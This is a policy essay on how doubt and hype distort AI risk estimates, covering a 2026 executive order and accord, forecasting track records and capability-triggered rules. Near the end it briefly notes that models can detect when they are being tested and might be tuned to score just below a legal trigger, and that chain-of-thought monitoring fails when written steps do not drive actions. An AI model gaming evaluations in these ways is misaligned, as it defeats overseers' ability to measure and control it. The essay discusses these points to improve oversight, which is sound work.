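President Trump responded to the 2026 calls on September 29 with an executive order and an agreement with the industry. The order replaced the term "Artificial Intelligence" with "Super Intelligence", according to the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026). Stanciuc reports in *Trump orders US agencies to call AI ‘super intelligence’* (2026) that the order told federal agencies to use the new name and gave the president's science adviser 60 days to draft a legal definition. Politico, quoted in Political Wire's *Trump Signs Order Renaming AI to ‘Super Intelligence’* (2026), described the renaming as an attempt to rebrand the technology "amid calls to rein in its development".

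Drew McDermott would have called the new name a wishful mnemonic, because a government gave every AI system the name of an ability that experts were still arguing about, and asked for a definition afterwards. The change could cause practical trouble even though it makes no model more capable or more dangerous. Sanders wanted to ban superintelligence, and anyone drafting a ban in those words would now need to specify whether it covered spam filters.

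In the accompanying accord, six AI companies accepted internal controls, audits and board oversight, as Mascellino (2026) reports in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*. The commitments are voluntary. Robles (2026) reports in *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* that the vice president praised the administration's preference for working with AI companies instead of regulating them. Amodei wrote that steps advocated in the accord were similar to his embedded evaluators, and he welcomed a new hotline between the United States and China for reporting AI incidents. The hotline is a small step towards the international effort the employees had requested.

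| Date | Government action after the calls | Binding on companies? |
|---|---|---|
| July 2023 | White House commitments from leading developers | No |
| October 2023 | Biden's executive order on AI | Yes, for reports on the largest models, until January 2025 |
| November 2023 | Bletchley Declaration and British testing institute | No |
| September 2026 | White House accord with six companies | No |
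| September 2026 | Order renaming AI | No, it instructs federal agencies |

The evidence of danger was much stronger in 2026 than in 2023, but the American response placed fewer duties on companies. The difference is probably due more to who was in the White House than to anything the models did. It is also early to compare the two responses, because governments had most of a year to respond to the 2023 letters, and the administration had already shown in June that it would restrict a model when officials saw a threat to national security. Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* (2026) reports that the White House was considering making the accord binding. If it does, companies will have to satisfy someone other than their own boards, the condition Karpf thought essential for outside evaluators.

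## How doubt and exaggeration distort risk estimates and the timing of rules

The employees who asked for a way to slow AI down and the critics who questioned their motives disagreed about how much harm AI could do and how soon. Officials in the other cases also needed to judge what a technology could do and when, and they often relied on someone who already had a firm view. In the table below, "changed" means policy would probably have been different without the claim or the evidence about it, and "justified" means the claim gave officials a reason for something they already wanted to do.

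| Case | Claim | Who drew the line | Later evidence | Policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apple's puzzles, 2025 | Reasoning models break down on complex problems | Apple researchers and Gary Marcus, between reasoning and imitation | Others confirmed the failures, but later models proved new theorems | Untouched, as far as anyone has documented |
| Lighthill report, 1973 | AI is not a coherent field and will not produce general systems this century | James Lighthill, between useful research and "building robots" | Right about the century, wrong about several particular abilities | Mostly justified |
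| Molecular assemblers, 2001–2003 | Nobody can ever build them | Richard Smalley, between real chemistry and a "pretend world" | Nobody has built one or shown that it is impossible | Justified, at most |
| California's bills, 2024–2025 | Evidence of catastrophic danger is too weak for strict rules | Gavin Newsom, between empirical evidence and speculation | Tests found more dangerous abilities within a year | Veto justified, later law perhaps changed |
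| European Commission, 2025 | AI will approach human reasoning in 2026 | 73 scientists, between science and marketing | Largely right about capability | Budget argument justified, AI Act untouched |
| White House, 2025–2026 | "Doomer" fears were wrong, then Claude Mythos was a security risk | David Sacks, between real progress and overhyped AGI | Progress did not slow, and British tests confirmed strong hacking ability | Justified in 2025, probably changed in 2026 |
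| Calls to slow down, 2023 and 2026 | AI is advancing too fast to control | Critics, between real dangers and imagined or self-serving ones | Testers confirmed some dangerous abilities, but nobody can measure the chance of extinction | Testing bodies probably changed, pause rejected |

The evidence about AI that probably did change policy mostly concerned particular abilities, such as hacking. Officials more often used general verdicts on whether AI was intelligent or overhyped to justify decisions they had already made. These seven cases are too few to establish a rule. They were also all public disputes, and an official who quietly drops a plan after reading a skeptical paper leaves little record.

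### Whether danger depends on genuine reasoning

A government might reasonably ignore the question of whether an AI system reasons, because harm depends on what the system does. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues take roughly this view of security policy in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a report from the American research organisation RAND. They argue that a model able to help design a dangerous pathogen is a concern as soon as it exists, even if nobody is selling it. Language models wrote most of the report's first draft, which RAND's researchers directed, checked and revised.

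Some well-known arguments against machine understanding are compatible with this view. In *The Dangers of Underclaiming*, Bowman (2022) warned language researchers against playing down their field's successes. One example is a 2020 paper in which Emily Bender and Alexander Koller argued that a system trained only on the form of language cannot learn meaning. Bowman accepts the argument if "meaning" refers to the relation between language and the world outside it. On that definition, a translation program works without meaning even if it uses a detailed internal model of the world for every sentence, as long as it built that model from text alone. The argument therefore gives no basis for predicting how well the program translates, or how well a similar program would write malicious software.

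The best reply is that no test covers every situation, and knowing how a system gets its answers can help predict what it will do in untested ones. In 2017, for example, a leading reading-comprehension system scored 81 out of 100 on a standard test but only 39 when researchers added misleading text to the passages. The first score was accurate but would have misled anyone who planned to use the system on less carefully prepared documents.

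But an unreliable system can still be dangerous. If a model succeeds in 10% of its attempts to break into a computer, and the attempts are independent, an attacker who makes 20 of them has an 88% chance of at least one success. A hospital, by contrast, could not use a model that gave the right diagnosis only 10% of the time. Unreliability protects people better when a failed attack exposes the attacker, or when the attacker can't tell which attempts worked, as might happen to a novice following instructions in a laboratory. In general, though, unreliability is a stronger reason to distrust a model's advice than to dismiss the danger of misuse.

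The process also matters for predicting how a model will handle new kinds of problem. Sarma and colleagues describe a long-running disagreement over whether larger versions of present systems would be enough to reach AGI, or whether such systems lack something essential, such as causal reasoning. If they do lack it, skill at attacking familiar software might not carry over to unfamiliar software. This hypothesis is reasonable, but similar predictions have quickly become outdated. Early in 2026, Sarma and colleagues listed FrontierMath, a set of very difficult mathematics problems, among the tests on which the best models were still well below expert level. Todd (2026) reports in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* that models had reached 94% by September. A supposed limit on models' reasoning is therefore a poor basis for a safety policy, although this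 result does not show that they can cope with every new situation, especially outside mathematics and programming.

Finally, a developer may plan to catch dangerous behaviour by reading a model's chain of thought. This works only if the text shows what drives the model's actions, and in experiments, many written steps have had little effect on the answer. A model could therefore perform perfectly and still be impossible to supervise this way. The developer can test for this by changing or removing a step and checking whether the model's behaviour changes, without settling whether the process deserves to be called reasoning.

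The danger an AI system poses does not depend on whether it genuinely reasons in the sense that philosophers dispute. But estimates of that danger sometimes depend on narrower facts about how the system produces its outputs, which researchers can investigate without agreeing on a definition of reasoning.

### How skepticism lowers the estimate

Capability skepticism is the view that others overstate what AI systems can do now or will soon be able to do. It is often correct, and without it companies' claims would go unchecked. It distorts risk estimates when people apply a sound criticism too widely or keep repeating it after the models have changed.

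Bowman found, for example, that papers were still citing the reading-comprehension result years later as evidence about current systems. By 2019, a newer model had scored 69 on the same altered passages, cutting the error from 61 points to 31. The original researchers had done nothing wrong, but people who cited their result without naming the model made an old weakness look permanent.

Bowman also randomly sampled ten papers on pretrained language models from the analysis track of a 2021 language-processing conference. None examined a model released after the summer of 2019, and five examined only BERT, which was released in 2018. The typical lag between a model's release and the paper about its failings was nearly three years. On one test of common sense, BERT did slightly worse than chance, while a newer model with a very similar design scored 96%. Careful analysis takes time, and Bowman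 does not blame researchers for every delay. But an official who reads a review of such work will compare the successes of new models with the failures of old ones, and may wrongly conclude that the successes are not real.

Apple's researchers avoided this mistake by testing models that were current in 2025. Their results became misleading only when readers treated them as a forecast.

Testers can also mistake their own lack of effort for a model's inability. A failure shows only that a model did not do a task with the instructions, tools and computing time it had. In the clearest case, language models that could not reliably solve the Tower of Hanoi puzzle with eight disks in one answer solved it with 20 when researchers divided the work differently. Limits on computation in the British hacking tests also made newer models look weaker. Sarma and colleagues report that outside evaluators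 often get substantially lower scores than developers do from the same models. The developers may be making their products look better than they are, or the outsiders may not know how to get the best results from them. Officials need the details of both tests to tell which explanation is right.

Some tests exaggerate weakness by design. Suppose a model answers 950 of 1,000 questions correctly, and a researcher builds a new test from the 50 it missed. The model will score zero on that test, despite its 95% accuracy on the original questions. Bowman points out that someone could do the same to a careful human, because people disagree about the right answer to some questions. Such tests help researchers find weaknesses, but their scores don't measure a model's overall ability.

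Bowman uses "underclaiming" to mean reporting a system's abilities as weaker than the evidence shows. Some researchers may underclaim deliberately to discourage companies from using harmful systems, but Bowman thinks this is likely to backfire. A company that finds a program useful for sorting job applications has little reason to believe a critic who says the program understands nothing, and may then ignore the same critic's accurate warning that it discriminates. This is plausible, but Bowman's evidence covers how researchers write and cite one another, not how companies react. Nobody has measured how often companies reject valid warnings for this reason.

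### How hype misdirects caution

Hype about AI capabilities can make people trust systems that fail. Sarma and colleagues describe a trial by METR in which experienced programmers were 19% slower with AI tools than without them, yet believed the tools had made them 20% faster. In another experiment, consultants who used GPT-4 did more and better work than those without it on tasks within its abilities, but substantially worse work on tasks outside them. Both experiments used models that are now old, so the figures are weak evidence of productivity in 2026. The METR trial still shows that people can use a tool for hours and misjudge whether it helps them, which is a problem for anyone who relies on users' impressions to decide where AI is safe.

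In an undated analysis written after ChatGPT's launch, the London think tank Chatham House criticizes governments for giving AI's expected benefits the same weight as its known harms. One national strategy, for example, balanced the "potential" of risk-scoring software in bail and sentencing against human rights concerns. Chatham House argues that there was ample proof of harm but only uneven evidence of benefit, and that a small efficiency gain from fraud-detection software is not comparable to a false accusation of fraud.

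Chatham House recommends giving AI's failures more weight than its successes. That is sensible when a government is deciding whether to rely on AI for bail decisions, but dangerous when it is deciding whether criminals could misuse a model, where one success can matter more than many failures. Some of the analysis is also out of date. It cites the slow arrival of driverless cars as proof of AI's shortcomings, but driverless taxis now carry paying passengers in several American cities.

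The evidence that alarm about the distant future draws attention away from present harms is weaker. *Governing rapid technological change* (Ojanen, Anttila and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 29 European specialists in AI policy in mid-2024. Several said they were more worried about near- and medium-term risks than about extinction, and the group's leading concerns for democracy included concentrated power, disinformation and discrimination. The specialists' priorities differed from those in the extinction statement, but the survey does not show that the statement had displaced their concerns. It was also small and included only a few respondents from industry. The experiments by Hoes and Gilardi found no such displacement among ordinary readers.

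Ojanen and colleagues also note that AI companies often use talk of a race to AGI to argue for limiting oversight. This kind of hype threatens present-day protections more directly, because a law against discriminatory software can seem like an obstacle to winning the race.

People who raise false alarms can also lose credibility. When Anthropic withheld Claude Mythos, for example, critics immediately brought up OpenAI's earlier warning about GPT-2. Similarly, AI Forecast Ledger's website *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) lists Geoffrey Hinton's forecast that radiologists would be obsolete by 2021 as a miss. Listeners might reasonably trust his dates less, but they shouldn't dismiss his reasons for worrying about AI, which don't depend on what happened to radiologists. These examples show that critics remember false alarms, but not how much this affects government decisions.

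### An illustration: the cost of a wrong probability

Errors about AI capability do the most damage when they change a decision. Suppose, hypothetically, that a safety rule costs 1 unit of money and would prevent a loss of 20 units. If the probability of the loss without the rule is p, the rule's expected benefit is 20p, which exceeds its cost when p is above 5%.

| Probability the evidence supports | Probability officials believe | What they do | Expected cost | Cost of the better choice | Extra cost |
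|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2% | Wait | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| 2% | 10% | Act | 1 | 0.4 | 0.6 |

In the top row, underclaiming leads officials to estimate the danger at a fifth of what the evidence supports. They don't adopt the rule, which saves 1 but leaves an expected loss of 2. In the bottom row, hype leads them to estimate the danger at five times what the evidence supports, so they spend 1 on the rule to avoid an expected loss of 0.4.

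An error in the risk estimate does no harm unless it moves the estimate across the 5% threshold. If the evidence supports 10% and officials believe 6%, they still adopt the rule. Finding out whether the evidence puts the risk above or below 5% is therefore more useful than reducing exaggeration in public debate.

The example also seems to favour action, because an unnecessary rule wastes at most 1, while a failure to act could cost up to 19 more than the rule. Sarma and colleagues give good reasons to be cautious about this conclusion. A badly designed rule may protect large companies from small competitors, obstruct the use of AI for defence, or discourage research without anyone noticing the loss. These costs are hard to count, so officials tend to leave them out. If the rule's true cost were 3, it would be worthwhile only at probabilities above 15%, and officials who waited at 10% would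 have been right. The same would be true if the rule cost 1 but prevented only a third of the loss.

### An illustration: an 18-month delay

Timing matters even if everyone agrees on the present danger. Suppose a legislature takes 18 months to pass a law, and the best models can handle one-hour tasks when it begins. The AI Security Institute has estimated that hacking ability doubles every eight months or, in another estimate, every 4.7 months. By the time the law passes, the models could handle tasks of about five hours at the slower rate and about 14 hours at the faster one.

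Old evidence makes the gap larger. If the bill's drafters relied on tests that were already a year old, the law would arrive 30 months after the measurements. By then, the ability would have grown about 13-fold at the slower rate and 83-fold at the faster one. Even a legislator who read every study accurately could therefore write a law for models that nobody uses any more.

A model that completes tasks 14 times as long isn't necessarily 14 times as dangerous, because defenders may use the same tools and some attacks may need skills that aren't improving. The doubling can also slow or stop, and a law written for the faster trend would then regulate models that nobody had built. The calculation shows only that uncertainty about the rate of progress can matter as much as uncertainty about what models can do now.

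### What the forecasting record shows

Todd compared forecasts with 18 months of AI progress and concluded that nearly everyone had expected too little. The general public and superforecasters, people with an excellent record of predicting geopolitical events, underestimated progress the most. AI experts did better but still expected too little. Most of those who expected too much were company leaders, and Todd found that what they predicted for six months ahead usually took six to 18 months.

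*Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports a survey that the Forecasting Research Institute ran between April 20 and May 11, 2026, with its regular panel of experts, superforecasters and members of the public. One question asked what length of software task AI would be able to complete 80% of the time by the end of the year. The best result when the survey opened was 1.5 hours. The median expert expected 3.4 hours, the median superforecaster 3.5 and the public 3. On May 8, three days before the survey closed, METR published a result of 3 hours 6 minutes for Claude Mythos Preview.

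| Question | Forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath score at the end of 2026 | Todd: 32%, higher than most | 94% by September 2026 |
| Score on LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test, at the end of 2026 | Todd: 23%, well above average | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic at the end of 2026 | Superforecasters: $90 billion | $100 billion by July 2026 |
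| Share of work tasks done with AI help at the end of 2025 | Most forecasters: 4% | 5.7% |
| AI solves a famous open problem in mathematics | Median of over 1,000 AI researchers: about 2054 | OpenAI published a solution in September 2026 |

The last forecast was the furthest off. It covered problems like the Millennium Prize Problems, seven famous mathematics problems that each carry a million-dollar prize. Less than two years after the researchers answered in December 2024, OpenAI published a computer-checked solution to one of them, found by AI, about 28 years before the researchers' median date. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reported a more optimistic forecast, in which the median expert gave a 60% chance that AI would solve or substantially help to solve such a problem by 2040. The early solution doesn't make that forecast wrong, but few of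 the people who gave it can have expected a solution only ten months later.

In mathematics and programming, underestimating AI has clearly been the larger error recently. There are several reasons not to extend that conclusion to AI as a whole.

Todd had argued in March 2025 that there was a significant chance of AGI by 2030, so he had some interest in finding that AI had moved quickly, but he reports his own misses openly. More importantly, one wrong assumption caused many of the misses. Todd explains that in early 2025 it was unclear whether a recent acceleration would last, and that many of his forecasts fell halfway between the old trend and the new one. The acceleration continued, but if progress had slowed instead, many of the same forecasters would have looked too optimistic.

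A different selection of forecasts gives nearly the opposite result. AI Forecast Ledger grades only the "loudest" public predictions, and by September 2026 it had counted one success and four failures, with six still open. The failures included Elon Musk's forecast that AI would be smarter than any human by the end of 2025 and Dario Amodei's that it would write 90% of code by then. Five predictions are a tiny sample, and people become famous for extreme forecasts more often than for moderate ones. The site also marks a forecast as missed on its due date, even if it comes true a year later. Both records can be accurate, because the most quoted people made bolder forecasts than the typical expert, who was too cautious, and their forecasts went too far.

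Even the bold forecasts erred in both directions. *AI 2027*, a scenario of very rapid progress published in April 2025, predicted that the largest AI company would be earning $38 billion a year in September 2026, when Anthropic was earning about $65 billion. But it overestimated the pace of progress on software tasks. A commenter on *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025) read one of the scenario's curves as predicting an 80% time horizon of four hours by the end of 2025, far above the 1.5 hours the panel used as its starting point the following April. Todd estimates that overall progress has run at 70% to 90% of the scenario's pace.

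The direction of the error has also changed over time. *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament* (2023) mentions a 2021 analysis of 64 resolved questions about AI, which found weak and inconclusive signs that forecasters had expected faster progress than occurred. A government that added a year or two of progress to every expert forecast might therefore get accurate estimates now but not later.

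The kind of question also matters, because computers can check answers in mathematics and programming, which makes progress easier to measure and models easier to train. *How 2025 AI Forecasts Fared So Far* reports that OpenAI's model o3 beat the median FrontierMath forecast for the end of 2025 a year early. But OpenAI had commissioned FrontierMath and could see most of the problems, which further weakens it as a measure. Some benchmark scores may therefore overstate progress in mathematics, although the solutions to open problems are real. Most forecasters expected AI to have little effect on output or employment in the wider economy by now, and Todd says they were right.

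Long-range forecasts are even harder to judge because nobody can score them yet. The panel's median expert gave an 80% chance that most panellists would agree before 2100 that AGI exists, and expected this in 2050 if it happened at all. The superforecasters said 2047. AGI here meant a system that could outperform highly skilled professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. The forecasters were wrong about mathematics in 2026, which is a reason to be less confident in these dates.

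Officials also cannot solve the problem by choosing the right kind of expert. In a 2022 tournament on existential risk, superforecasters and specialists were almost equally accurate on short-term questions, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*. Both groups did better than members of the public but no better than simple algorithms. Todd's finding that AI experts did better than superforecasters may therefore apply only to a period of unusually fast progress.

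Most importantly, these forecasts are about capability rather than harm. People who underestimated a mathematics score by 60 points may not have underestimated the chance of catastrophe. The record is a good reason to distrust claims that a dangerous ability is decades away, but it is not a direct estimate of how often people would use that ability to do damage.

### Rules triggered by measured capabilities

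Lawmakers can depend less on forecasts by writing a rule in advance that takes effect only when a test shows it is needed. A law might, for instance, require stronger protection against theft once an independent tester finds that a model can take over a simulated company network without help. Skeptics could support such a law because it would impose little burden if the ability never appeared, and people who expect rapid progress could support it because nobody would have to spend 18 months passing a law after it did.

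Sarma and colleagues propose triggers of this kind for reviewing policy. Their examples are AI systems that can independently complete software projects lasting several weeks, or that automate more than half of AI research. But they warn against letting such measurements automatically set off a particular response. AI has already passed professional examinations and other milestones without any dramatic change in policy, and people tend to dispute what a milestone means once a model reaches it.

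This objection applies most strongly to broad milestones. A test of whether a model can attack a particular kind of network has a clearer meaning than a test of whether it can reason. Committing to an expensive response years ahead would still be risky, because officials cannot know how good the defences will be. A reasonable compromise is to require cheap measures, such as reporting and protection against theft, as soon as a test is positive, and to require a public decision on more expensive measures by a set date. Officials could still decide to do nothing more, but they would have to explain why.

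Tests also become less useful as models improve. GPT-3 scored about 43% on a widely used test of general knowledge introduced in 2020, and GPT-4 scored 86.4% three years later. Since then the best models have scored so similarly that the test barely distinguishes them. A legal trigger based on test scores would need a procedure for replacing old tests, and some of the questions would have to stay secret. Developers might also train a model to score just below the trigger, and models can sometimes detect that they are being tested. Compute thresholds are cruder, but a company can't avoid them by making its model perform badly, so they remain useful for deciding which models to test.

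### Tests that opponents agree on in advance

In the argument over Apple's puzzles, both sides found reasons to keep their conclusions after seeing the results. They could have avoided part of the quarrel by agreeing beforehand on the tools the model could use, the number of attempts, the computing budget and the result that would count against each side. Such an agreement would make any later change of standards obvious to everyone else, though it would not completely escape the experimenters' regress, since people can always regret having agreed to a test.

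Bowman's advice on reporting failures would be a good start for such an agreement. He asks researchers to state what kind of model failed, whether it was much weaker than the best available, and whether someone had designed the test to trick that model or a similar one. He asks for this only when a model fails, because developers are likely to repeat a success with each new model, but nobody is as likely to repeat a failure. For policy, it would be better to ask for similar details about successes too, including how much help the model had and how many attempts it took.

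People who disagree about whether AI systems really reason will find it easier to agree on tests of what a system can do than on tests of how it does it. Sarma and colleagues suggest watching whether models that cost $10 billion or more to train can handle unfamiliar problems, causal questions and long tasks. They concede that nobody yet knows how to design an evaluation that reliably separates real generalization from a sophisticated use of familiar patterns. Two researchers who disagree about which of these a model is doing could still agree on whether it has found a working attack on a new piece of software, and that would usually be enough for a security official.

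### Independent evaluators

Companies have too much at stake to be the only ones testing their models. Sarma and colleagues describe how Meta submitted a specially tuned version of its Llama 4 Maverick model to a public ranking that differed substantially from the version people could download. Mathematicians who wrote problems for FrontierMath learned of OpenAI's funding and access only on the day OpenAI announced o3's score. A good score under such conditions may still be accurate, but outsiders can't easily verify it.

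To be independent, evaluators need enough computing time and access to the full model, as well as a different employer. Without these resources, they may report that a model is safe only because their tests were weak, so a remedy for hype would lead to underclaiming. Evaluators can also have their own interests, since a testing body may find it easier to raise money when models look dangerous. Publishing the methods, budget and failed attempts would help with both problems, though some details of hacking or biological tests would have to remain secret. Using more than one evaluator, each paid by a different institution, would also help keep a single body's assumptions from shaping every result.

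The tests would also have to be frequent, because an annual assessment could miss most of a rapid improvement. For this reason, Sarma and colleagues recommend tracking several indicators continuously.

Good measurements can still go unused if enforcement is weak. The specialists whom Ojanen and colleagues questioned mostly agreed that enforcement would matter more to the durability of Europe's AI rules than the rules' scope or technical details. An evaluator that finds a dangerous ability can do little if the regulator has no staff to read the report or no power to act on it. The three remedies therefore work best together, with opponents helping to design the tests, independent evaluators running them, and a law already requiring officials to respond.
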